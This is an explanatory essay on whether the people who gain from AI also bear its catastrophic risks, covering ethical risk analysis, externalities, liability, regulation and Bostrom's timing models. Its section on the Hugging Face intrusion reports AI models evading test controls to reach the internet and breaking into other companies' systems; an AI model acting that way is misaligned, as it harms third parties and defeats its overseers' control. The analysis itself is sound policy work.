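# Do the people who gain from AI also bear its catastrophic risks?

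## Who gains from AI, who is exposed to its failures and who decides

Companies that build advanced AI systems choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it to the public. Their choices bring revenue to the companies and useful services to many other people. They also create danger, because a capable enough system could fail, or help someone do harm, in ways that affect people far beyond its customers. A common complaint is that AI developers collect the gains from releasing such systems while everyone else bears the danger. Some people reply that a worldwide catastrophe would harm the developers too and that the public shares the gains, so mostly the same people stand to gain and to lose.

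Suppose a company trains a model that can run a software business or a research laboratory with little supervision. Its engineers put the chance of a catastrophe after release at one in a hundred, and the directors release it anyway. The company's shares rise. A nurse in Lisbon uses the model to check drug interactions and finds it very good. The directors, the nurse and a fisherman in Ghana who has never heard of the company now all face the same one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe, but nobody asked the nurse or the fisherman whether the model should be released.

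The directors are insiders, meaning anyone who decides on an AI system's development or release or owns a stake in it. The nurse and the fisherman are outsiders, meaning anyone else exposed to what the system does, whether or not they use it. Overlap is the extent to which the people who gain from AI are also the people exposed to its failures. People who make the complaint assume that overlap is small, and those who give the reply assume that it is large.

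### Three roles

Professional risk analysts usually define a risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. The resulting number doesn't show who chose the danger or who profits from it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that this definition ignores the moral difference between risking one's own life to earn a fortune and risking somebody else's.

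The three-party model of risk sorts people into the risk-exposed, the beneficiaries and the decision-makers. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) calls these roles "distinct but compatible", meaning that one person can hold two or all three. The three roles can be divided among different people in exactly five ways, each with a familiar example.

| Who decides | Who gains | Who is in danger | Everyday case |
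|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | An adult smokes alone at home |
| A | A | B | A factory owner burns cheap coal upwind of a village |
| A | B | B | A surgeon operates on a patient without asking |
| A | B | A | A swimmer goes in after a drowning stranger |
| A | B | C | An official licenses the factory, the owner profits and the villagers breathe the smoke |

The smoker faces by far the highest probability of harm, assuming the swimmer is a good one. Hansson puts the chance that smoking shortens a smoker's life at up to 50%. Yet most people would say the smoker wrongs nobody, as long as he knows the facts and keeps the smoke to himself. The villagers can have a grievance even if their probability of harm is thousands of times smaller. Hansson's own version of the factory case is a polluting plant in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total health risk. The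 neighbours bear all of the health risk but get a much smaller share of the benefits. Hansson thinks it is implausible to justify the plant by adding up everyone's risks and benefits, as a standard risk-benefit analysis does.

The patient both stands to benefit from the operation and bears its risks, so she doesn't have the villagers' grievance. She has a different one if the surgeon never asked her. If she agreed to the operation, she took part in the decision, and her case is much closer to the smoker's. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) applies Hansson's approach to health care. The factors it takes from that approach include whether benefits and risks are distributed justly, whether people accept the risk, and how much they can influence it. An operation can distribute benefits and risks justly even if the patient didn't accept the risk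 and had little influence over it.

An AI release spans several rows of the table. The directors decide, profit and would suffer in a worldwide disaster. A small shareholder gains and is exposed but has almost no say. The nurse is like the patient whom the surgeon did not ask. The fisherman is closer to the villagers, unless the model eventually lowers the price of his medicine or fuel, which would make his position more like the nurse's. Much of the disagreement about overlap is about how many outsiders are like the nurse and how many are like the fisherman.

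Hansson's 2018 method turns this sorting into a procedure. The analyst first identifies the people concerned and their roles, then classifies them more finely, looking for ethically problematic combinations of roles. For AI, the obvious candidates are people who decide and gain without matching exposure, people who are exposed but neither gain nor have a say, and people who are exposed and gain but have no say. The analyst then weighs risk against benefit for each individual, examines the distribution, and asks whose rights are at stake and who has power over whom. Hansson intends the method to supplement the usual estimates of probability and severity, which are still needed.

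*Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) has already applied the method to software, in this case services that bundle transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. In a snapshot of 129 projects, about 86 percent let the operator change the system instantly, without giving users time to withdraw their money first. These users chose the service and benefit from it, but they depend on what the holders of the upgrade keys decide. The people who gain from a system can therefore be largely the same people who are exposed to its failures, and still have almost no control over it.

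Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) argue in *Ethical risk for AI* that people who cannot decide about a system's risks depend on those who can. This puts them in danger of domination, a term from republican political theory for being subject to another's decisions without a say in them. One of their examples is the robotaxi, which exposes pedestrians to risk even though, unlike the passenger, they did not order it.

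It is fairly clear in outline who makes the decisions about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered a survey in successive rounds. The median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. One respondent reasoned that developers decide the design, structure and critical settings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received high ratings for most categories of risk. These ratings are opinions about who ought to deal with the risks, and do not show that anyone has given developers the right to choose how much danger other people face.

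### What kind of danger

Economists would call the factory's smoke an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who chooses the action and isn't reflected in what that person pays or earns. The benefits of AI can be externalities too. If the model lets the nurse catch an error that would have killed a patient, most of that value is not reflected in the company's earnings.

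An inspector could map the villagers' exposure to the factory's smoke, and the owner could avoid it by living on the other side of the hill. The danger from AI is a diffuse global risk, which means it would reach people everywhere, with no identifiable group near its source. The people who gain from AI would therefore find it much harder to avoid than the factory owner would find the smoke.

People tend to confuse two kinds of diffuse risk. A common-fate catastrophe kills everyone or no one, while a partial catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic with too little vaccine, harms only some people. The argument that those who gain from AI also bear its risks is strongest for common-fate catastrophes, which would kill them along with everyone else. It is weaker for partial catastrophes, because a danger that threatens every country can still kill mostly people who cannot escape it.

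### When is a release worth the danger?

A developer who is unsure whether an AI system is safe can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm, holding back a safe system and losing or delaying its benefits, or it can miss a danger and release a system that then causes serious harm. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) illustrates them with an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Grounding a sound aircraft causes a delay of some hours, while flying a defective one may kill everyone on board, so hardly anyone disputes which mistake to avoid. People do disagree about AI, because the losses from a false alarm could be much greater than a delayed flight.

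The trade-off between the two mistakes has a simple form. Let B be the benefit of a release that turns out safe, H the cost of a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Count holding the system back as zero. Release brings B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so its expected value is

(1 − p)B − pH.

This is above zero when B is greater than p(B + H), that is, when

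p < B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which release is not worth it to whoever decides. Suppose B = 2 and H = 98, measured in the same unit. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the release is worth 1.98 − 0.98 = 1, and the directors in the example above were right to go ahead. At 3%, it is worth 1.94 − 2.94 = −1, and they should have waited. Doubling both B and H leaves the threshold unchanged because it depends only on their ratio.

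The threshold therefore depends heavily on who sets the two values. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, warns that a loss figure covering only the operator's costs, such as refunds, fines and legal exposure, leaves out harm to users and third parties. A deployment can then look efficient because its victims are cheap to compensate. In the numerical example, a company that counts only 8 of the 98 units of harm will use a threshold of 2/10, or 20%, which is ten times the threshold that suits everyone together. A company can also set its threshold too low by ignoring benefits to outsiders and so understating B. Which error is larger depends on each party's share of the gain and the loss.

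Even a company that intends to count losses to everyone can skew the figures. *agent-risk* (2026), a method for assessing changes to AI agents, acknowledges that a deployer could pick a loss figure or a safety margin that favours approval. It proposes that the deployer declare the figures and the decision rule before anyone reads the test results. This prevents the company from adjusting the figures afterwards, but it can still choose favourable ones at the start.

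There are also reasons to doubt the formula for this kind of danger. The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that outcomes average out over many repetitions. Hansson gives the example of seat belts. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory belts and 400 without, then requiring belts will save about 100 people a year, because there are so many accidents. He says this argument fails for extreme events such as a nuclear war, which don't happen often enough for the losses to average out. A common-fate catastrophe from AI would also be an event of this kind.

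The formula also leaves no room for special caution about large disasters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who counts deaths equally and maximizes expected value cannot prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1-in-100,000 chance that fifty do. Many reasonable people might have that preference, and they would want a threshold below B/(B + H). *RADE* goes further for severe harms to people who did not accept the risk, setting a fixed limit that no amount of benefit can raise. So B/(B + H) is best used to compare what different parties would accept, and it needs more argument before it can serve as a rule for what they should accept.

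### Three claims in one complaint

People who say that developers gain while others bear the danger usually mean at least one of three things, and often all three.

One is a prediction that developers' incentives will lead them to release systems when the probability of catastrophe is too high for everyone taken together. It would be false if the directors cared enough about the harm, whether out of conscience or fear for their own lives. Overlap bears directly on this prediction because directors who would die in the catastrophe include some of H in their own calculation, though they may not include enough to prevent such releases.

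Another claim is that the distribution is unfair, which even perfect incentives would not settle. Hansson imagines a society in which a higher class leads a protected life while a lower class does the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone gains on balance, but the arrangement still looks unjust. He concludes that people may put someone at risk only within a wider system of risk-taking that benefits her and gives her a fair share of its advantages. For AI, a large overlap between those who gain and those at risk could show that the system benefits the fisherman. It would not be enough to show that the system is equitable, particularly if the directors get a fortune and he gets slightly cheaper fuel for the same danger.

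The third claim is that developers are not entitled to make this choice for other people, however well they make it. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a driver who speeds recklessly through a town and hits nobody. He may have wronged people without harming them, and a developer whose release turns out to be safe could do the same.

Hansson defends ordinary driving on the grounds that each driver endangers the others but has the same permission in return, and the exchange leaves all of them better off. AI lacks this reciprocity, because the fisherman cannot train a frontier model and expose the directors to it.

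Philosophers of risk distinguish some of these questions. In *Risk*, Hansson (2013) lists separately when it is justified to expose others to a risk, whether an exposed person's consent justifies it, and what a fair social distribution requires. In public argument, the claims are easily confused. One expert in the Delphi study wrote that governance bodies are essential "until incentives are aligned to the public interest". If bad incentives were the only problem, fixing them would make governance bodies unnecessary. But someone who makes the authority claim would want the public to have a say even then.

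Overlap between the people who gain from AI and the people exposed to its failures does not determine who decides. Everyone on earth could share equally in the benefits and the danger while five directors still made the decision. Overlap may therefore largely answer the claim about incentives but leave the claim about authority unanswered, unless there is a separate reason to think that a shared gamble does not need the consent of those who share it.

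## The case that AI developers profit from a danger they impose on others

Long before people accused AI developers of profiting from a danger they impose on others, they made the same complaint about pesticides, steel mills and nuclear reactors. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette developed this complaint into an argument about those industries in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), and much of her argument also applies to AI.

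### Who should bear the doubt

Shrader-Frechette distinguishes two risks that arise when nobody knows whether a technology is safe. Producer risk is the chance that a regulator rejects a safe technology, in which case the manufacturer loses sales. Consumer risk is the chance that the regulator accepts a harmful one, in which case the public suffers the harm. For AI, producer risk is the chance of a false alarm, and consumer risk is the chance of missing a real danger.

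With the same evidence, a regulator can usually reduce the risk of approving a dangerous AI system only by raising the risk of blocking a safe one. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. A lenient standard stops 8 of the dangerous systems and 10 of the safe ones. A strict standard stops 18 of the dangerous systems and 196 of the safe ones. Moving to the strict standard prevents 10 more dangerous releases but blocks 186 more safe ones. Shrader-Frechette points out that the two kinds of mistake harm different people.

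She thinks experts tend to favour the producer, partly from the scientific habit of wanting strong evidence before announcing an effect. A cautious scientist may call the link between a fungicide and cancer unproven for a decade while people eat the fungicide in their bread. Criminal courts also prefer one kind of mistake, since they would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one.

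She rejects both analogies. A scientist doing pure research tries to avoid false beliefs, whereas a regulator decides what will happen to other people. Criminal courts favour the defendant because he is the vulnerable party, with the most to lose from a mistake, but with a hazardous technology the public is more vulnerable. It has less information and less money than the manufacturer, and a cancer patient who sues must prove what caused the cancer. After a toxic chemical got into cattle feed in Michigan in 1973, local officials denied the farmers' claims, detailed newspaper reports took two more years to appear, and nine million people ate contaminated meat. An AI company that refuses to delay a release unless somebody proves the system dangerous gives its own product the protection that a court gives a defendant.

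Shrader-Frechette gives further reasons for deciding doubtful cases in the public's favour. She holds that protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits. She also says that industry gets most of the benefits, so "they ought to bear most of the risks and costs". And death is what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson calls an incompensable harm, because no amount of money can make it up to the victim. Shrader-Frechette concludes that anyone who wants to expose the public to a hazard has the burden of proof, though she accepts that the benefits in a particular case could overturn this presumption.

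One example of the reasoning Shrader-Frechette argues against dates from 1987, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on emissions from the coke ovens at steel mills. Risk assessors working for the steel industry objected that the limits were too expensive for a danger of, at most, one extra cancer per thousand residents. Shrader-Frechette replies that the government typically regulates any risk above one death in a million, so the industry wanted residents to accept about a thousand times the usual limit. The assessors didn't discuss compensating the residents.

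Shrader-Frechette responds to the objection that the economy needs risky industries and that everybody gains from a healthy economy. She answers that people once defended slavery on similar grounds. In her view, society may give some people a worse deal than others only if this benefits everyone, including those who get the worse deal.

AI developers could use this answer to defend themselves, because a release might pass her test if AI would make the fisherman in Ghana better off despite the danger. Her claim that industry gets most of the benefits also fits a steel mill better than a model that a nurse uses every day. A false alarm about that model would harm the nurse as well as the industry.

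### The part of the cost that a developer doesn't pay

In economic terms, the complaint is that danger from AI is an externality. A company that built a human-level AI and kept it under control would probably collect much of the economic gain, at least at first. If the AI escaped control, the developers might die too, but nearly all of the harm would fall on people outside the company. By the same reasoning, companies will do too little safety research, because a good safety method helps everyone, while its inventor can charge for only a fraction of the benefit.

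One proposed remedy is apocalypse insurance, under which an AI developer pays in advance, directly to everyone whose life it puts at risk. The developer pays in advance because ordinary liability insurance, which pools risk, doesn't work for human extinction. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own, each can put a tenth of their wealth into a fund, which will on average cover the damage. But an insurer would sell a policy against extinction for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay a claim.

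Compensating everyone for a catastrophic risk from AI would be extremely expensive. If people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $5, then at the same rate a one-in-a-hundred chance would cost $50,000 per person, or about $400 trillion for eight billion people. That is several times what the world produces in a year, and most people would probably want a higher rate for the larger risk. The developer could offer a share of its future profits instead of cash, but it is unclear how much of those profits it is entitled to offer. If a more careful company would have delivered the same benefits two years later, the developer has only made them arrive two years sooner.

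No existing institutions could run such a scheme, and people would disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. The scheme is mainly useful for measuring how serious the complaint is. A developer that releases a dangerous system without paying the people it endangers imposes a risk that they would charge a great deal to accept.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model the externality argument mathematically. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do grows with the technology's capabilities.

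In the simplest case, let N be what a sector produces in a year with the new technology and O what it produces with the old one. Society should want the sector to switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left-hand side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck with it. The bracket is the long-run loss if the sector does get stuck, which is the old output it gives up plus damage of δN a year, minus what it still produces. The discount rate is ρ, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

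A private company makes the same calculation but replaces δ with a smaller number, γ, the part of the damage that the company itself suffers. This makes the right-hand side smaller, so the company switches too early.

The difference can be large. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, the two technologies start out equally good, the old one grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. For a sector where the damage would be four times its output (δ = 4), the inequality first holds after about 40 years. A company that suffers only half of that damage (γ = 2) will switch after about 29 years.

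The model also implies, surprisingly, that when the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly. Its greater power makes a disaster worse, and a short delay sacrifices little compared with the very large gains that come later if all goes well. Companies in different sectors may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to use it. A uniform tax can slow adoption but can't change its order, so they also consider banning the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until it has a better record.

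Acemoglu and Lensman assume rather than prove that companies suffer only part of the damage, and they use their model to work out what follows. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, though they acknowledge that faster adoption might be right if people learn by using it. The assumption that matters most for whether gains and risks overlap is that each company keeps everything it produces as profit. The model therefore leaves out people like the nurse, who gets more from AI than she pays for. Large benefits of that kind could make companies adopt the technology too slowly.

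### Why the courts would not collect

If a developer had to compensate everyone it harmed, the harm would become part of its own costs. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor who favours more liability for AI companies, explains why current US law falls short of this. Under ordinary negligence rules, victims have to show that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the tests were weak. Weil wants courts to treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the person responsible pays for the harm however careful they were.

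Even this rule fails for the largest harms. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance. The company therefore has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would kill one million people or ten million.

This raises the risk threshold a company uses, B/(B + H). Suppose a company worth $50 billion would gain $5 billion from a safe release, nobody else would gain, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its threshold would be 5/(5 + 10,000), or about 0.05%. But it can't lose more than it owns, so a board that cares only about money would use 5/(5 + 50), or about 9%, and accept a risk roughly 180 times too high.

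Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that the victims bear the rest of the loss. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States, and thinks no AI company could cover a catastrophe on this scale alone. He proposes making the other leading AI companies pay the remainder, with the riskier ones paying more. Each company would then have a reason to watch its rivals. A company might also become more careless if it expected its rivals to pay, so Friedman's main safeguard is that they would pay nothing until that company had spent everything it had. The companies could pay more together than one could alone, but their combined wealth is still limited, and they couldn't compensate anyone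 after human extinction.

Weil proposes a different remedy. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, he would have the court charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did. This works only if such near misses are common. In his example, if there were a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to a thousand times the largest insurable amount. If that amount were $10 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion, less than the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Weil accepts that governments may need to approve AI systems in advance if near misses are rare.

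### Taxing a harm that the developer doesn't expect

The textbook answer to an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it does to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this tax fails for AI because developers and regulators disagree about how much harm to expect. Their 2026 revision adds a number, χ (chi), for how much the developer itself suffers from the harm. With χ = 0 the developer doesn't suffer at all, and with χ = 1 it suffers as much as one ordinary household.

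Suppose there are 1,000 households and a licence for the AI sells for $10. Everyone expects each licence to do 2 cents of harm to every household, for example through fraud or political polarization. The total harm is $20, so the licence does more harm than good. A developer with χ = 1 still sells it, because it earns $10 and suffers only 2 cents of harm itself. Out of self-interest, it would stop selling only if the harm to each household exceeded $10, about a thousand times the 1-cent level at which society should want it to stop.

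A tax equal to the actual harm would fix this if everyone agreed about the danger. The developer would expect to pay $20 in tax on a $10 licence and would keep the product off the market. But a developer more optimistic than the regulator might expect only half a cent of harm per household, and so only $5 in tax, and would go ahead. A developer that is sure its system is harmless will ignore the tax, however high the rate.

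The regulator could instead charge in advance, based on its own estimate. This works better, but an optimistic developer would still test the system on too many people because it expects the trial to go well. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer really believes, and a developer could lower its tax bill by pretending to be more worried than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should control the release directly. It would first decide whether to allow general sale or limit the number of users, and after the trial it would approve or withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best outcome, and nobody needs to find out the developer's beliefs. But they define the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more worried than society. If the regulator were too pessimistic, the same policy would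 produce false alarms. A trial is also useless if the first release can't be reversed, so in that case they recommend allowing or forbidding the system based on the evidence available at the start.

Developers do sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 limited access to its AI system Claude Mythos to learn about the risks. In their model, a developer with no exposure to the harm would have no reason to restrict a product that people wanted to buy. The example therefore counts against the claim that developers bear none of the danger, but it is compatible with the view that they bear too little.

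### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models were taking an internal test of their hacking abilities and got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of their safeguards for the test. It says the intrusion was an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

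The losses fell mainly on Hugging Face. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* that OpenAI's models downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and that OpenAI said none of its own customers' data, products or services were affected. Hugging Face also had to go through about 17,600 separate actions to reconstruct what had happened. Shivam recounts in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face and kept exploring* that Hugging Face found the models had reached only one kind of customer content, a set of answers to the hacking test stored in five datasets. The models had also got into a computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

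The test harmed Hugging Face, and would have done so whether or not it was a customer. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the work, so the public was getting no service from it. But OpenAI learned what its model could do, which is useful commercially as well as for safety.

The separation between those who gained and those who bore the risk wasn't complete. The models also broke into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and outsiders have an interest in companies testing for dangerous abilities. The harm was also modest. Hugging Face survived, knows who was responsible and can ask for compensation, unlike the victims of an extinction. The incident is therefore better evidence about small and partial harms than about a catastrophe that would reach everyone, though it does look close to what Weil means by a near miss.

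It also fits Shrader-Frechette's point that the people at risk usually know less than the people creating the risk. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that a team inside OpenAI had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. On July 20, it contacted Hugging Face about the July intrusion, which had ended a week earlier.

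## The case that the people who gain and the people at risk are largely the same

The main reply to the complaint is that AI developers would die in a worldwide catastrophe too, and that the public shares the gains. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made this reply most directly in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes 2024) had announced a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. A condensed version of the report compared AI companies to chemical companies that pollute rivers and to large banks whose failure endangers everyone else. It warned that AI companies would earn enormous profits while society at large bore the costs. Barnett replied that this argument seemed wrong to him.

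Barnett accepts that AI has negative externalities, but says every technology does. An existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, falls on developers as well as on the rest of society. He therefore finds it unclear whether rational, fully informed developers would have any incentive to race dangerously. He thinks the main danger comes from the difficulty of predicting what will happen once AI has been in wide use for decades. A developer that would suffer the consequences along with everyone else may still act unwisely because it doesn't foresee them.

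### Ignorance or externality

The diagnosis matters because ignorance and selfishness have different remedies. In the earlier example, a release has 2 units of benefit, 98 units of harm and a risk threshold of 2%. Suppose the real probability of catastrophe is 3%. An ignorant developer counts all 98 units of harm but believes the probability is 0.5%. A selfish developer knows the probability is 3% but counts only 8 of the 98 units, which raises its threshold to 20%. Both go ahead when they should have waited, because the real probability is above the 2% threshold.

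Better evidence about the danger would stop the ignorant developer but not the selfish one. If developers were charged for the other 90 units of harm, the selfish developer would wait, provided it could pay, because it would now count all the harm. The ignorant developer would add the 90 units to the 98 it already cares about, which would lower its threshold from 2% to about 1%. It would still release the system, because it believes the probability is only half that.

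If AI's negative externalities are large and its positive ones don't outweigh them, Barnett thinks the solution could be a tax on AI development or a regulation with a similar effect. If the problem is instead ignorance, he would put more effort into finding out how AI is likely to affect the world.

In practice, ignorance and externalities are harder to separate. Companies do too little safety research because others share the benefits, so an externality causes part of the ignorance. Ignorance can also justify stricter rules than a tax, because an overconfident developer will ignore a tax, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out.

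In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he was still adding to in 2024, Barnett (2020) argues that society usually regulates new technologies too heavily and will probably do the same with AI. He also expects the ignorance to shrink as developers gain experience. In another comment on the Founders Pledge report, he disputes the claim that developers must make a powerful AI safe on the first try. He says today's systems are already fairly general but far too weak to overpower humanity, and he expects their abilities to keep growing in steps. Developers would then make many attempts at safety before the stakes became extreme, and each attempt would supply evidence about the next system.

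This is a reasonable hope, but it depends on lessons from weak systems still applying to strong ones, and on developers acting on what they learn. OpenAI had relevant evidence before the intrusion at Hugging Face and was slow to use it.

### Patients lose from both mistakes

Drug approval is probably the clearest existing case in which either kind of mistake harms the same people. If a regulator approves a useless drug, patients get its side effects and no benefit. If the regulator rejects or delays a drug that works, patients with the same disease stay ill or die. Shrader-Frechette calls the first mistake consumer risk and the second producer risk, but an unnecessary delay may take years of life from patients as well as sales from the manufacturer.

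The statistician Leah Isakov and the financial economists Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat built a method on this fact in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By convention, a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, however deadly the disease. The three researchers instead looked for the error rate that would do patients the least total harm.

They assigned one level of harm to treating a patient with an ineffective drug and another to leaving a patient without an effective one, and estimated both from US data on how much death and disability each disease causes. A larger trial makes both mistakes less likely but exposes more volunteers to an inferior treatment, so they chose the trial's size and error rate together.

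Whether a strict or a lenient drug approval standard is better for patients depends on the disease. Suppose manufacturers submit 1,000 drugs, half of which work. A strict standard approves 10 of the useless drugs and rejects 150 of the effective ones, while a lenient standard approves 120 useless drugs and rejects 30 effective ones. Count each useless approval as 1 unit of harm. For a deadly disease with no good treatment, rejecting an effective drug might do 10 units of harm. The strict standard then does 10 + 1,500 = 1,510 units of harm, and the lenient one does 120 + 300 = 420. For a milder disease, rejecting an effective drug might do only half a unit of harm. The strict standard then does 10 + 75 = 85 units of harm and the lenient one 120 + 15 = 135, so patients are better off with the strict one.

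Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found differences of this kind between real diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly on average, the optimal chance was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the conventional limit was slightly too lenient.

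If the people who gain from AI were largely the people at risk, a regulator wouldn't have to choose between protecting the public and protecting industry. It could set the standard by weighing what the public stood to gain against what it stood to lose. A strict standard would sometimes be wrong even for a regulator that cared only about the public, which is a serious objection to delaying a release for the public's sake whenever there is doubt.

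Unlike a useless pancreatic cancer drug, which harms only the people who take it, a dangerous AI system could kill people who never used it. A regulator can also use different standards for pancreatic and prostate cancer drugs, but a single AI release exposes everyone to the same catastrophe, whether they have as much to gain from AI as a pancreatic cancer patient has from a new drug or are healthy and content with their lives.

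### An operation on everyone alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the whole world. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is about when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on patients who will otherwise die, rather than to playing Russian roulette with humanity, as other writers have. In his comparison, the AI developers are the surgeons and are also among the patients. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by developing cures and restoring old bodies to youthful health.

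He gives the same answer to people who argue that anyone who builds AI is going to kill them and their children. According to Futurism, he told *Wired* that he was "irked" by such people. He points out in his paper that if nobody builds AI, everyone alive today will die anyway, most of them within a few decades.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, everyone's yearly chance of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

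(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This is the threshold B/(B + H) again, measured in years of life. A successful launch gives the average person 1,360 extra years, and a catastrophe takes away 40, so the average person's gain-to-loss ratio is 1,360/40, or 34. Someone with a ratio of R should accept any risk below R/(R + 1), which here is 34/35, or about 97%.

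A smaller gain in lifespan lowers the limit sharply. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, they would gain 20 years and still risk losing 40, so the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom also allows for the quality of those years and for people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years in his formulas, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, because most of the extra centuries are too far away to add much.

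| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as a year now | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |

These limits also assume that people are willing to gamble with their years. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. The toss leaves life expectancy unchanged, but people who refuse it value the years they already have more than the extra ones. When he adjusts the simple model for this, using a measure of caution from health economics, the limit falls from 97% to about 93%, so a mildly cautious person would still accept an enormous risk.

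The bigger limitation of the simple model is that it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom's next model includes it, much as a heart patient might postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. An immediate launch would raise life expectancy from 40 years to 700, but under this model it would be better to wait about nine years, until the risk has fallen to about 19%. About 2.5% of people die during each year of delay and miss the chance to benefit, so waiting is worthwhile only as long as it reduces the risk enough to make up for that loss. If the initial risk were 80%, the best wait would be longer, but the launch should still happen when the risk reached about 19%.

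The 97% figure is therefore only the risk at which launching immediately stops being better than never launching. It isn't the risk people should accept if they can make the system safer first. Bostrom's later models usually favour moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He says this isn't a policy recommendation either, because nobody fully controls the timing and an attempted pause could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes.

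The most important assumption for this dispute is that both the good and bad outcomes reach everyone. In the simple model, a catastrophe kills everyone at once, and a success gives everyone access to the new medicine. Bostrom recognizes that people differ, for instance in age and health, but he deliberately leaves out the extra profits and glory that might go to participants in a successful launch. He therefore calculates what would follow if the people who gain and the people at risk were nearly all the same, which can't show that they are.

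In the simple model, he also assumes that medicine won't make much progress without superintelligence. If researchers found an effective treatment for ageing by other means, it could make sense to wait much longer for a safer launch. He considers this possibility in his later models but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

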